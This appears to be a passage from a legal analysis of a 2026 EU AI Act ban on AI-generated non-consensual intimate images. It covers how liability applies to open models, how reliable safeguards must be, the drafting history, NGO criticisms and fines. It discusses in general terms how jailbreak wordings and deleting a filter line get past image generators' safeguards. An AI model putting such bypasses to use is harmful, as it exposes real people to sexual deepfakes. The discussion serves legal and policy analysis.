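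The retraining is probably a significant technical modification, so the original company should not be responsible for it. Deleting one line is much harder to classify. It changes the software, but anyone with basic programming skills can do it in a minute, and others can follow instructions from a forum. If the model produces intimate images as soon as the check is gone, an authority could reasonably conclude that the check was never an adequate safeguard. The cleaned training data would then matter far more than the check.

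It is also unclear whether the third company has supplied an AI system. Article 5 applies to systems, and a file containing a model may need other software before anyone can use it. Recital 12 mentions open-source releases in discussing corrective measures, so the legislators evidently expected some of these releases to count as systems. A company that adds a simple interface to its download would find it harder to argue that it had not supplied a system than one that publishes only the model.

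The company can't delete the copies on other people's computers or stop people from using them. Under Recital 12, though, corrective measures need only be reasonable given how the provider released the system. The company could publish a corrected version, withdraw the old one from its own page and ask hosting sites to remove the pornographic version.

It is also unclear whether the ban covers products launched before 2 December 2026, because the Act defines placing on the market as *first* making a product available. The rule that exempts some older high-risk systems from later requirements does not exempt them from Article 5, which suggests that the legislators meant the bans to cover existing products. That reading is easier to apply to a website that its provider updates every month than to a model file published in 2024.

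### How reliable safeguards must be

Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the prohibited material, while recital 12 also accepts those that sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The article takes precedence, but a court would probably require something closer to the recital's softer wording, because no known safeguard stops every attempt and a literal reading of the article would ban nearly every capable image generator.

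Neither provision contains a number. An invented example shows why choosing one is difficult. Suppose that each attempt to obtain a prohibited image has a 2% chance of success, and that a persistent user tries 50 different wordings. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

If the provider reduces the chance per attempt to 0.1%, the same user has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). But if users make 100,000 attempts a month, the safeguard still lets through about 100 images. A provider could accurately report the 0.1% and a victims' group the 100 images, so an authority would have to decide whether to judge the safeguard by the single attempt, the persistent user or the monthly total.

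The difficulty of an attack also matters. An attack that involves only typing needs no technical modification, but if a skilled tester needs days to find wording that gets past an image generator's safeguards, the provider could argue that the attack was not reasonably foreseeable. That argument would fail once someone posted the wording online, because anyone could then copy it in seconds. The duty to correct reported misuse is therefore important even for a provider with good safeguards at launch.

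### Deployers and private users

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make the prohibited material. An advertising agency may therefore use the generator with the weak word list to make pictures of shoes, even though the provider should not have released it. The agency has not broken the ban if the generator unexpectedly produces a nude image of a real model. An agency does break the ban if it gets round a good filter to digitally undress a celebrity.

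This division is sensible, because an ordinary customer can't test a provider's safeguards. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated edition of *Article 5* shows that the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. A man at home who uses AI to turn a photograph of his neighbour into a nude image is therefore not a deployer, and the ban does not apply to him. National criminal law may still punish him.

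Much of the abuse on X seems to have come from such private users. The Act covers them only indirectly, by requiring the provider to anticipate what they will do.

### The 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices

Before the new ban, the European Commission had already written in its February 2025 guidelines on Article 5 that the prohibitions also apply to general-purpose systems. It expected providers to build in effective and verifiable safeguards against foreseeable misuse, as far as feasible and proportionate, and to exclude prohibited uses in their terms.

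Two of the older prohibitions illustrate this. Employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A general chatbot that can analyse voices might let a call-centre manager ask which employees sounded resentful this week. The other prohibition is on social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personality and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. This is also possible with a general tool. Under the guidelines, the provider should take precautions against both uses, even if it advertises neither.

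The guidelines are not binding, and Article 5 does not spell out this duty for the older prohibitions. The new ban turns a similar expectation into law, but only for intimate images and child sexual abuse material. A provider accused over emotion recognition could plausibly argue that the legislators knew how to write a test based on foreseeable misuse and chose not to extend it. The Commission could just as plausibly reply that the amendment responded to one urgent problem and left the older prohibitions as they were.

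The same test would be hard to write for discrimination in hiring or housing. An authority can recognise a nude image by looking at it, but can't recognise a discriminatory shortlist that way, so "reliably prevent" would have no clear meaning.

### How the wording changed

In May 2025, most member states at a meeting on the prohibitions saw no need to amend Article 5, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). They had too little experience of the prohibitions, which had applied for only three months. But when the Commission examined 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025, it flagged sexual deepfakes of real people, including minors, as a practice that Article 5 did not cover. The bans on manipulation did not cover these images because they do not manipulate the victim into doing anything.

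The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act did not include a ban on such images. After the Grok incident, several governments asked for one. Their drafts appear in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), which dates from February. Spain called its proposal a "red line". Ireland supported a ban but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. Finland opposed adding any prohibition that might delay the rest of the law.

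France and Spain got the ban into the Council's negotiating position in March, with reported support from Germany and Slovakia, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI*. Two committees of the European Parliament proposed their own version the same month. The drafts would have treated providers quite differently:

| Draft | When it would apply to a provider |
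|---|---|
| Spain, February 2026 | The system has the objective or effect of falsely showing someone in an intimate setting, and significant harm is likely |
| France, February 2026 | The system is designed to make sexually explicit content without consent |
| Parliament's committees, March 2026 | The system makes such images, unless the provider has effective safety measures |
| Final law, July 2026 | Such images are the purpose, or a foreseeable and reproducible outcome without adequate safeguards |

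Under the French draft, the company with the weak word list could have escaped the ban because it did not design its generator to undress people. Under the Spanish draft, even a company with excellent safeguards might have broken the ban if a few harmful images got through, because those images would have the same effect regardless of the safeguards. The final test avoids both results, but it requires deciding which safeguards are adequate.

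Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that both the Council and Parliament wanted to exclude systems with effective safeguards from the ban, and that the Council's version expressly covered child sexual abuse material. Parliament's committees would have extended the exemption to deployers with effective safeguards, so a company could have claimed the exemption while deliberately making the banned images itself.

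The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. A negotiating table from the next day, published by the Bavarian business association vbw, shows that they deleted the recital containing Parliament's exemption. In the final law, safeguards protect only a provider whose system has another purpose, and a deployer's liability depends on what the deployer was trying to do. The standard for safeguards also changed from "effective" to "reasonable and adequate", which leaves more room to consider the particular product. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records that Parliament adopted the agreed law on 16 June and the Council on 29 June.

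### Criticisms and the legislators' answers

AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation based in Berlin and Zurich, supported a ban during the negotiations. In *Addition to the AI Act*, its policy staff Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) were mainly worried about liability. They argued that a provider can't rule out every jailbreak and should be liable only if its safeguards are inadequate. They also argued that anyone else who removes the safeguards from an open model should be responsible for the resulting system.

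The legislators accepted most of this. The final ban applies to a general system only if its safeguards are inadequate, and recital 12 makes allowance for open-source releases. But they did not expressly move responsibility to the person who removes the safeguards. Article 25, which turns some customers into providers, covers only high-risk systems. Someone who retrains the third company's model and publishes it under their own name probably becomes a provider under the Act's general definition. It is unclear how the Act treats someone who only publishes instructions for deleting the check.

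Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann also wanted image editors to obtain consent for any picture of a real person, except in art and satire. The legislators limited the consent requirement to intimate material. A general requirement would have protected the women whom Grok users depicted in bikinis, but it would also have required everyone in a group photograph to agree before someone could brighten it.

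EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, was more critical. Its joint paper with Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch and others, *The AI Omnibus* (2026), calls the harms real and severe but warns that the ban's concepts of intimacy and sexual content may be too broad. Providers might therefore block consensual adult material, sexual health information or the work of researchers who test for abuse. EDRi also objected to holding a provider liable merely because someone can jailbreak or adapt a general system.

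The legislators respond in recital 14 that the ban is "closely tailored". It covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, allows consensual material, and requires only reasonable safeguards for general systems. Recital 12 expressly allows medical images and apps that let people try on clothes virtually. These limits answer much of the objection to the ban's legal scope.

They do less to prevent over-filtering. A provider risks a large fine if it lets through too many prohibited images, but none under this ban if it refuses a lawful one. The easiest way to avoid the fine is to block all nudity, which would also block some pictures for breast-cancer leaflets and life-drawing classes. That may be acceptable for a general image editor, but it would affect sex workers and sexual health organisations more than other users. The legislators could have reduced this incentive by also requiring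 providers to limit wrongful refusals.

EDRi also argues that the emphasis on body parts distracts from the real issue for adult victims, which is consent. The bikini images support this, because a woman can feel humiliated by a picture that exposes nothing on recital 12's list. But a wider ban would have required authorities to decide which clothed images are degrading, which would have added to EDRi's own worry about overbroad terms.

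The remaining objection is procedural. Article 112 of the Act provides for a yearly review of the prohibitions, and EDRi wanted the legislators to use it, with proper consultation, instead of adding a ban to a law meant for simplification. The Commission sent its first review to Parliament and the Council on 20 May, two weeks after the negotiators had reached their deal. In it, the Commission identified the same gap but promised only further analysis. Waiting would probably have produced clearer wording, but it would also have left the gap open longer.

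### Fines and enforcement

Article 99(3) of the Act sets the maximum fine for a prohibited practice at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €140 million.

For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever amount is *lower*. If the company behind the undressing app has a turnover of €1 million, its maximum fine is only €70,000. The most blatant offender in the three examples may therefore face the smallest penalty. An order to withdraw the app would hurt the company more, if an authority can find it. The Act applies to providers outside the EU that sell into it, but an anonymous operator abroad can ignore an order and reopen under another name.

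The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises AI systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model and those that form part of very large online platforms. It would therefore be responsible for Grok on X. It would also be responsible for Grok on its own website, which the Digital Services Act did not cover, because the same group makes both the system and the model. National authorities would usually deal with a small undressing app built on another company's model.

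Before it finds a breach, the AI Office must send the provider its preliminary findings. It can accept a provider's promises and make them binding, or order changes and impose a fine. If the provider ignores an order, the AI Office can also impose daily penalties. The rules on its fines overlap, because they refer both to the 7% limit for prohibited practices and to a lower limit for breaches of "any applicable provision". The 7% limit should take precedence for prohibited practices, because it would otherwise have no effect.

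The AI Office must publish its decisions, including the names of the companies and any penalties. These decisions could give other providers examples, which Article 5 lacks, of safeguards that an authority considered adequate and failures that it considered too frequent.
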